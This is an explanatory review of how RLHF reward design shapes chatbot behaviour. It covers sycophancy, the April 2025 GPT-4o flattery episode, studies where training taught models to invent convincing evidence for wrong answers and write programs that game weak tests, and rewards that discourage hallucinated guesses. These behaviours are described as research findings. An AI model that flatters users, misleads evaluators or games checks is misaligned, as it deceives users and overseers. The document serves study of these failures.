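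Sycophancy also comes from other stages of training, and preference training may not be its main source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during the later RLVR stage.

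*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy began at different stages of training. Base models already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After post-training, models changed their answers more often in response to this objection, even on questions where they had been most certain. In the Tülu 3 family, models were most likely to do this after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made it less likely.

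These results weaken the claim that reward models create sycophancy, but they don't rule out preference training as a cause. The models that Yang and colleagues tested learned directly from preference pairs, through DPO or a similar method, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning against a reward model. Also, other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning, so the tested models could have learned a tendency to agree by imitating them.

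### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

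OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The update had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It described this as an early assessment and did not give separate figures for the effect of each change.

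OpenAI's tests before release had produced good results, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests relied on measures like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Users' approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test, so a model that had learned to win approval too easily would do well on both. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

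Another weakness of thumbs ratings is that the rater is usually the person whose opinion the model has just praised, whereas a hired labeller reads someone else's conversation. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour responses that confirm it. They did not test this, but the GPT-4o episode is consistent with it.

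### Convincing people of wrong answers

A policy can also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential experiment on this. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more money for correct judgements.

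| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong responses approved before training | Wrong responses approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements on the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

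The share of right responses hardly changed. The trained model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. The programming result is evidence about limited tests more than about reward models, because Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for that task. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how their evaluators worked.

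Later work has undermined the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code, which cut off some of the inputs, including about 35 per cent of the programming prompts. They point out that a model that can't learn to be right may well learn to be persuasive instead. When they reran the experiment in the second row of the table with a newer starting model and a more realistic set-up, the misleading behaviour disappeared. Once they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to make the model much more accurate.

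They did not rerun the other two experiments or question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The incentive is probably strongest on problems the policy can't solve, where a convincing wrong answer is the best it can offer. Wen and colleagues' results are poor evidence of how often properly built training teaches a model to mislead.

### Loss of variety

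Labellers compare two responses at a time, so their choices don't show how much a policy's responses should differ from one another. The reward model also scores each response separately. A condolence letter scores the same whether its opening sentence is new or also opened the last thousand letters, so the policy gets no extra reward for varying them.

Small differences in score can have large effects here too. If a policy uses ten opening sentences equally often and one of them scores 0.3 higher than the others, training with β = 0.1 would raise that sentence's share from 10 to 69 per cent at the optimum. One person asking for one letter might be pleased with the result, but thousands of people would receive letters that start the same way. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made responses substantially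 less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, although it also helped models cope with new kinds of input.

### How far better data and graders help

One could argue that the method is sound and that these faults come from particular datasets and labellers. The strongest evidence is that formatting misleads the best of the newer reward models far less often than it misled an older one. Better supervision of labellers has also helped. In a project before the 2020 summarisation work, labellers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and they often disagreed with the researchers about quality. For the 2020 project, OpenAI gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which was high.

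Attempts to remove a bias often have side effects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a significant length bias in every reward model it tested. Some newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for long responses, could prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two ways to make scores depend less on length. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting one bias can also redirect the policy towards another if the reward model relies on several misleading cues that tend to occur together. In the experiment with bold text and lists, filtering the training data reduced the bias but made the reward model considerably less accurate on a general test. The researchers' own method achieved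 a better balance between reducing bias and preserving accuracy.

Sycophancy is harder to correct through data, because agreeing is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred responses in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences were often in cases where the user deserved agreement. Penalising all agreement would therefore teach the policy to contradict people who are right. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that applies only when the user's belief is false, and prove that it can stop training from increasing sycophancy with the smallest possible change to the policy. To use it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, including implied agreement. The policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

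A labeller who knows the truth can choose a response that corrects a misconception over one that agrees with it, and enough choices of that kind would teach a reward model to favour corrections. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, on the grounds that a single choice between two responses can't separate being better from being more agreeable. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much favouring the truth could help by telling a model to be sycophantic and selecting the best of 4,096 responses to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time with Claude 2's reward model, and about 25 per cent with an imaginary grader that always preferred the truth.

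The difficulty is finding labellers who know the truth. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between responses that endorsed a misconception and responses that corrected it, without looking anything up. The workers chose less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Experts should do better in their own fields, which is a reason to hire them, but there is much less evidence on how far this would reduce sycophancy in a finished chatbot. Even perfect judgements would not restore variety to the chatbot's responses. To do that, a developer has to change the training objective, for example by strengthening the KL penalty, which also limits how much the policy can improve.

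## What happens when one grader replaces the other on the same prompts?

Most comparisons of checkers and reward models change the prompts along with the grader, and often the starting model too. For example, in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared four models they had trained on chat requests, using a reward model, to four reasoning models that other teams had trained on mathematics. Their models averaged between 42 and 54 on tests of chat and creative writing, and the mathematics models between 8 and 37. But three of the mathematics models had learned largely by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, with no checker involved, so we can learn little about graders from the gap. A fair test keeps the starting model and the algorithm fixed, and changes the prompts and the grader one at a time.

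### One recipe, three sets of prompts

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test. Every main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, and used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings, with no KL penalty. The policy went through its prompts 15 times and wrote about 61,000 responses in all, which took roughly three hours on eight processors.

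The three sets of prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web and chat requests. The web questions were mostly about science and engineering, but some were about business, economics and history. Only 4.4 per cent of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics.

A rule-based checker graded the mathematics answers, and a small language model checked answers to the web questions against reference answers. Other runs used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the grader, the reward model that led RewardBench 2 at its publication. The two mathematics runs used the same problems in the same order, so they differed only in the grader.

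| Prompts | Grader | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Language model with reference answer | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
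| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Scores on the first three tests are the percentage of problems solved. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use general requests. A language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is a win rate. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length.

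On the mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model lowered the MATH500 score by one point, or five problems. Yin and colleagues trained another configuration twice with different random seeds, and its MATH500 scores differed by two points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The reward model's lead on AlpacaEval 2 was also modest, at 4.4 points. The checkers led on the MBPP programming exercises, by 3.5 points after training on mathematics and by 6.1 after training on web questions.

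Changing the prompts made a much bigger difference to chat. With the same reward model, moving from mathematics to chat requests raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.3 to 61.2 and left MATH500 almost unchanged. The grader mattered more on web questions, where the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues suggest that good and bad responses to these questions can differ more in ways other than the final answer. Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers had trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

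Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. Their design can't test this fully because no checker can grade the chat requests. The best evidence for the claim is the comparison on web questions, which both graders could score.

The pattern held in four of the runs repeated with an 8-billion-parameter model. MATH500 scores were 82.4 for the model trained with the checker on mathematics, 79.8 with the reward model on the same problems and 81.0 with the reward model on chat. On AlpacaEval 2, the same three runs scored 35.6, 39.1 and 63.6.

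The checker's lead was less consistent on the hardest mathematics. The smaller model scored 14.3 per cent on AIME after training on mathematics with a checker, and 11.7 per cent after training on chat with a reward model. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that specialised training still helps on such problems. With the larger model, the chat run led by 15.7 per cent to 13.5.

### Whether the judge shares the reward model's tastes

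As with DeepSeek-R1's chat scores, part of the gain may arise because the reward model and the main judge, the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct, score the same kinds of answers highly. The mathematics tests are similarly biased toward the checker, since both reward a matching final answer, so it is more impressive that the reward model kept up with the checker on MATH500.

The chat-trained model's longer responses may have raised its scores. Its typical response on AlpacaEval 2 was 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the models trained with checkers. Yin and colleagues recalculated the Arena-Hard scores with a statistical correction for length and formatting, and the chat-trained model still led the mathematics model trained with a checker, 77.0 to 62.8.

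A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rescored three of the models. The chat-trained model still led the same mathematics model, by 21.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and by 40.5 to 32.8 on Arena-Hard. But its Arena-Hard lead was half as large as with the first judge.

These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on length, formatting or one judge's biases. But both judges were language models, so people might not agree with them. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. When Yin and colleagues repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models from the same family, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to about 54, while the Arena-Hard score rose slightly.

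### Why chat training raised mathematics scores

Surprisingly, a model trained on so few mathematics problems did as well on MATH500 as one trained only on mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model recognises correct answers and good reasoning. This could explain why the reward model could replace the checker on mathematics problems, but it explains less well why using chat requests as prompts worked just as well.

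A simpler explanation is that the base model could already solve many of the problems and needed to learn to give a complete answer and stop. Before training, it hit the length limit on 25.6 per cent of Arena-Hard requests. After training, the mathematics model trained with a checker hit it on 3.2 per cent and the chat-trained model on 1.4 per cent. Much of the improvement also came early, as one pass through the chat requests, only four batches, raised the MATH500 score to 77.2 and produced nearly three-quarters of the eventual gain. Code scores rose about as much after training on mathematics data that included almost no programming.

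Yin and colleagues argue that the models really did reason better. The share of MATH500 responses with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20, while answers that were right but badly formatted had been rare from the start. However, they counted degenerate responses, such as those that kept repeating a phrase, as reasoning errors, so a model that merely stopped producing these would also seem to reason better.

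Exposure to chat text can't explain the gain, because fine-tuning the same base model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations lowered its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 46.2. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so it can improve how the model uses an ability without replacing its way of solving problems. Random rewards raised the mathematics scores of an earlier Qwen model, but the comparison includes no run with random rewards, so it can't show how much of the gain required an informative grader.

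If much of the gain came from learning to respond properly, it should shrink in a model that already does so. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to between 46.8 and 47.8 in the two mathematics runs and the chat run, a much smaller gain than Qwen's. Training on mathematics with a checker raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.5 points, compared with 25.6 for the Qwen base model. Chat training with the reward model raised Llama's score by 14.3.

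*Tülu 3* reports a similar result for a model that had already had preference training. The checker stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6, but raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 33.5 to 34.5. Checker training seems to improve conversation mainly in models that have not yet learned to converse.

### When the checker does better

The reward model also falls behind on mathematics when the chatbot has already had extensive reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, researchers at Meta trained one such chatbot, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems with answers that rules can check. They used the same Skywork reward model as Yin and colleagues, and tested the results on five sets of competition problems. The average score rose from 35.2 per cent to 37.3 with the reward model and to 39.6 with a checker. Nearly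 all of the reward model's gain came from one competition. On the other four, the average rose from 38.2 to 38.3 with the reward model and to 42.9 with the checker.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, found a smaller difference with Qwen3-4B-Base. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, then trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems with either a checker or a reward model specialised in mathematics. The average score on four tests rose from 48.2 per cent to 58.3 with the checker and 56.4 with the reward model. They also used rule-based matching to mark these tests, which might have favoured the model trained with the checker, but that model kept a similar lead on two further sets marked by a language model.

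The order reversed when Tao and colleagues trained on problems whose answers are hard to match by rule, where a checker can miss correct responses even though it has the right answer. Training with the reward model then gave 55.1 per cent, and training with the checker gave 47.4, slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. When the Meta researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on such problems, neither grader improved its average by as much as one point.

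Results also depend on which reward model the developer chooses. All the reward models that Yin and colleagues tested had learned from the same preference data. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, switching to a different reward model, Athene-RM-8B, lowered the competition average from 35.2 to 29.8 per cent. The choice also mattered on chat, where one of Bhaskar and colleagues' models averaged 39.0 on three tests after training with a newer Skywork reward model, but only 14.8 with an older one, ArmoRM. The finding that a reward model can replace a checker therefore applies only to good reward models.

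A capable enough grader can beat a checker without knowing the answers. The Meta researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to work through each response before scoring it. Qwen3-1.7B reached 41.2 per cent when trained with this grader, compared with 39.6 per cent on the same problems when trained with the checker. The grader was nearly 20 times the size of Qwen3-1.7B, so it could often judge solutions that the smaller model struggled to produce. Developers of the largest models may have no grader with such an advantage.

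### Reasoning before replying

Yin and colleagues trained small models briefly on single questions, with responses of at most 3,072 tokens and no extended reasoning. Their results may not apply to current chatbots, many of which reason at length before they reply. Developers usually use checkers to train models to reason this way, but Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether they could use a reward model instead, on ordinary requests. In their method, the policy first writes a plan or chain of reasoning, then a reply, and the reward model scores only the reply. The reasoning still changes, because training reinforces it along with the reply. Scoring the reasoning as well made the results much worse.

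One study used about 7,500 real chat requests to compare each reasoning model with a counterpart trained in the same way to reply immediately. Across 40 training runs with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and three algorithms, the reasoning models scored an average of 3 to 7 points higher on three chat tests and 1 to 3 points higher on creative writing and general knowledge.

Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of these gains. Most of the models had first learned to reason by imitating examples, and some were already ahead at that stage. After fine-tuning, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B led its non-reasoning counterpart by 6.8 points on the chat tests, and reinforcement learning with GRPO reduced the lead to 3.7. The runs that skipped fine-tuning are better evidence of its effect. Before GRPO, the base models did no better with a prompt that asked for reasoning than without one, but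 afterward the reasoning versions led by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen.

Language models again judged the chat tests. In a small blind comparison, human raters preferred the reasoning version of one model on 31 of 50 requests. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 6 per cent of the time, so this is only mild support for the reasoning version.

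Bhaskar and colleagues also trained one reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B in three ways from the same starting point:

| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat with a reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Both, in alternate batches | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

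Here each kind of training mainly improved performance on its own kind of task. Chat training added only 0.6 points on MATH-500, while mathematics training added 5.9. With Qwen3-4B-Base, by contrast, chat training had produced almost the full gain in mathematics.

Part of the difference may depend on whether the model already reasons before replying. Across the four models that Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO, chat training raised MATH-500 scores by 4 to 22 points in the versions that replied at once and by 1 to 5 points in the versions that reasoned first. A reward model may encourage a model that replies at once to write out more of its working, which helps with mathematics, while a model that already does this has less to gain. Some of the larger gains also restored ability lost in fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 45.2 before fine-tuning,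 28.8 after it and 50.6 after chat training.

The same experiments show that a reward model can't replace a checker on some checkable tasks. On IFEval's checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas, chat training with GRPO lowered the score of the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.0 to 36.4 per cent, and that of the non-reasoning version from 50.5 to 36.8. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward model's difficulty in telling whether a response has obeyed such an instruction. Yin and colleagues found little difference between the graders on checkable tasks, but tested only mathematics, science and code.

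### Combining the two graders

Developers can also score each response with both graders. *Tülu 3* tested this on grade-school mathematics by adding a reward model's score to the checker's reward, using six strengths of KL penalty. The checker's reward alone gave better results on grade-school mathematics, and adding the reward model's score made results noisier, especially the average over all tests. The paper advises against combining the two.

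Tao and colleagues also found that simply blending the two signals made training unstable, but they got good results by limiting the reward model's influence. The earlier example of eight responses to a mathematics problem shows the difficulty. The reward model gave the fluent wrong response 1.4 and the terse right one 0.2. If the checker adds 1 for a right answer, the right response's total rises to only 1.2, and the wrong response still scores higher.

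Their method instead uses the reward model only to rank accepted responses against each other and rejected responses against each other. It rescales the scores so that accepted responses fall in a narrow band around 1 and rejected ones in a narrow band around 0. If each band extends 0.05 either side, the clear right response would get 1.05, the terse right one 0.95 and the fluent wrong one 0.05. Any response the checker accepts therefore scores higher than any it rejects. GRPO can also learn from groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, because the reward model still ranks them.

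Training with the combined reward produced a score of 62.0 per cent on the four mathematics tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the checker alone. The combined method also gave more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores varied widely. The gain over the checker alone does not contradict the *Tülu 3* result, because Tao and colleagues used a reward model made for mathematics and did not simply add the scores.

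Another option is to use each grader on different prompts. Yin and colleagues trained two models on the same mixture of half mathematics and half chat. When the reward model graded everything, the trained model scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. When a checker graded the mathematics half, the scores were 81.0 and 46.5. The gain in mathematics is close to the difference between random seeds, and Arena-Hard scores were almost identical, so neither arrangement was clearly better.

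They also applied the graders one after the other:

| Order of training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a checker, then chat with a reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with a reward model, then mathematics with a checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The first order gave the highest MATH500 score of all the 4-billion-parameter runs. But the models trained in two full stages had twice as much training as the others, so the score doesn't show that a sequence is better than a single stage of the same total length. Comparing the two orders with each other is fairer, but the difference is small and each order was run only once.

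Ending with mathematics lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 after chat training to 52.2, while ending with web questions lowered it only to 60.4. Starting with mathematics may also limit what chat training adds later, because the model trained in that order reached only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. However, its Arena-Hard score was slightly higher than that of the model trained only on chat, so only one of the two tests shows a loss.

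## Which grader teaches a chatbot to admit what it does not know?

A chatbot that lacks an answer can say so or make one up. Researchers call a plausible falsehood stated with confidence a hallucination. A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else scores a hallucination and "I don't know" the same, so it doesn't reward the honest response more.

### Why a plain checker rewards guessing

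Suppose a user asks for the birthday of an obscure composer about whom the model has learned nothing. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess earns about 0.003 on average, while "I don't know" earns exactly 0. Guessing pays at any chance above zero. To change this, a developer can subtract c points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

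p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 at 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 at 90 per cent. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would gain 0.2 by answering under a penalty of 1, but lose 0.6 under a penalty of 3.

Rewarding "I don't know" works as well as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, the confidence threshold for answering is again 75 per cent. GRPO would compute the same advantages under either scheme.

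In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this arithmetic to explain why hallucinations persist despite years of work to reduce them. They focused mainly on tests because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but its error rate was above three-quarters. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

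Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025 in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). When the penalty was one point, telling GPT-5 about the scoring raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

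Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that incentives are not the cause of hallucinations. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind these chatbots, can only continue a text and has no internal sign that a continuation lacks a factual basis. They conclude that only an external system that checks claims can stop hallucinations. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain. Experiments can test whether a model can learn when to abstain.

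Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case when they argue that a reward can't supply missing facts. Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to pretraining, even when the training text contains no errors. They expect a base model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong if 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't measure the two separately. Training experiments can help separate them, because they change the reward while the model's knowledge stays roughly constant.

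### Teaching refusal with unanswerable questions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how a plain checker affects refusals. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems that all had answers. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as a problem with a necessary number removed. They instructed each model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. On one set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of the time before training and 8 per cent afterwards. The other three models ended at 1 per cent or less.

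The checker scored refusals no lower than wrong answers, yet refusals became less common, probably because of the problems the model could sometimes solve. On those problems, a refusal scores below the average response, so training discourages refusing. The model then also refuses less often on questions where refusing is right.

Shi and colleagues next replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85 per cent of the unanswerable problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was the same as after ordinary training, but its accuracy on grade-school problems was 85 per cent instead of 90. The smallest model still refused only 4 per cent of the unanswerable problems and needed 30 per cent of its training problems to be unanswerable before it learned to refuse. Faulty training data may explain some of the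 lost accuracy, because another language model wrote the unanswerable versions and only 87 per cent of a hand-checked sample were valid.

The training also seemed to carry over to unanswerable factual questions, which the same model refused 99 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical or scientific problems, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well.

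Recognising a faulty question is also different from recognising one's own ignorance. On an answerable problem, this reward still gives 0 for both a refusal and a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. On an answerable question, it encourages guessing even more strongly, because it deducts a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. When a question is clearly answerable, a model therefore scores better by guessing than by admitting ignorance, even if the guess is unlikely to be right.

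### A separate reward for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question: two right, four wrong and two "I don't know". If the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the wrong answers and the "I don't know" responses would get the same advantage, −0.58. With the three-way reward, the right answers get +1.51, the "I don't know" responses +0.30 and the wrong answers −0.90.

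The difference is larger when the model can't answer at all. If it gives six wrong answers and two refusals, a right-or-wrong reward gives every response an advantage of zero. The three-way reward gives each refusal an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so training can use the questions where the model most needs to admit ignorance.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one set of factual questions and tested it on that set and three others. These are the average results, in per cent, when the model had to answer from memory:

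| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Right or wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstentions, raising right answers by 4.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 10.2. The three-way reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and lowered right answers by about one point. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, right answers fell further, from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent.

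When the researchers supplied retrieved documents with each question, the three-way reward raised Llama's right answers from 37.7 to 44.4 per cent and cut its wrong answers from 54.1 to 18.8 per cent. On a subset of questions that almost no version of the model could answer, the version trained with this reward abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the version trained with a reward that only marked answers right or wrong was wrong nearly every time. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer can't learn when to abstain.

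*TIAR* (2026) notes that the three-way reward sets a fixed threshold of 50 per cent. A developer can move it by changing the reward for "I don't know", which *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a setting to adjust in training on medical and mathematics questions. If that reward is a, answering pays above a probability of (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values, supplying documents and testing on the set used for training:

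| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as expected from the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0, but they judge the results by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which favours the setting trained on that same trade-off. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent lost 6.1 points of right answers and avoided 3.6 points of wrong ones. That is a poor exchange for a quiz, but it could be a good one for questions about drug doses, where an error may do far more harm than a missing answer.

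*TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on each question, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Abstaining and answering are still worth the same at a success rate of 50 per cent, so the threshold doesn't move, but the model is pushed harder towards the better choice on either side of it. Each fixed penalty sets one threshold and so trains a model for only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a single model to follow different confidence targets.

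### When the model stops answering

Penalising errors can lead a model to refuse every question during training, and it can then get stuck. Its refusals all earn the same reward, so it has no difference in reward to learn from, and it no longer makes the attempts that would show it can answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

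In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested abstention with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 70.1 per cent of its grade-school training problems correctly. Averaged over all the problems, answering has a lower expected reward than abstaining when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. At a high enough penalty, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the test problems, when ideally it would have refused only those it was likely to get wrong. No run with a penalty below the predicted threshold of 2.34 ended this way.

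The threshold changes as the model improves. At 80 per cent accuracy, attempting an answer would still be worthwhile with a penalty of up to 4. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend starting with generous rewards for honest attempts and reducing them once the model has become more accurate. They tested this on logic puzzles, where the alternative to an attempt was a bluff that was certain to be rewarded. With the generous start, the model still gave the honest verdict at least 67 per cent of the time after the rewards were reduced. When they used the lower rewards from the beginning, it did so no more than 47 per cent of the time by the end.

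### Rewarding accurate confidence

A chatbot can also give an answer together with a percentage for how sure it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with the reward

correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q:

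1. If the answer is right, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the reward is −q².
2. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives an average of 2pq − q².
3. This equals p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating the true probability. Because p² grows with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the model gets an average of 0.36 by stating 60 per cent and 0.20 by claiming certainty. A plain checker would give an average of 0.6 in both cases.

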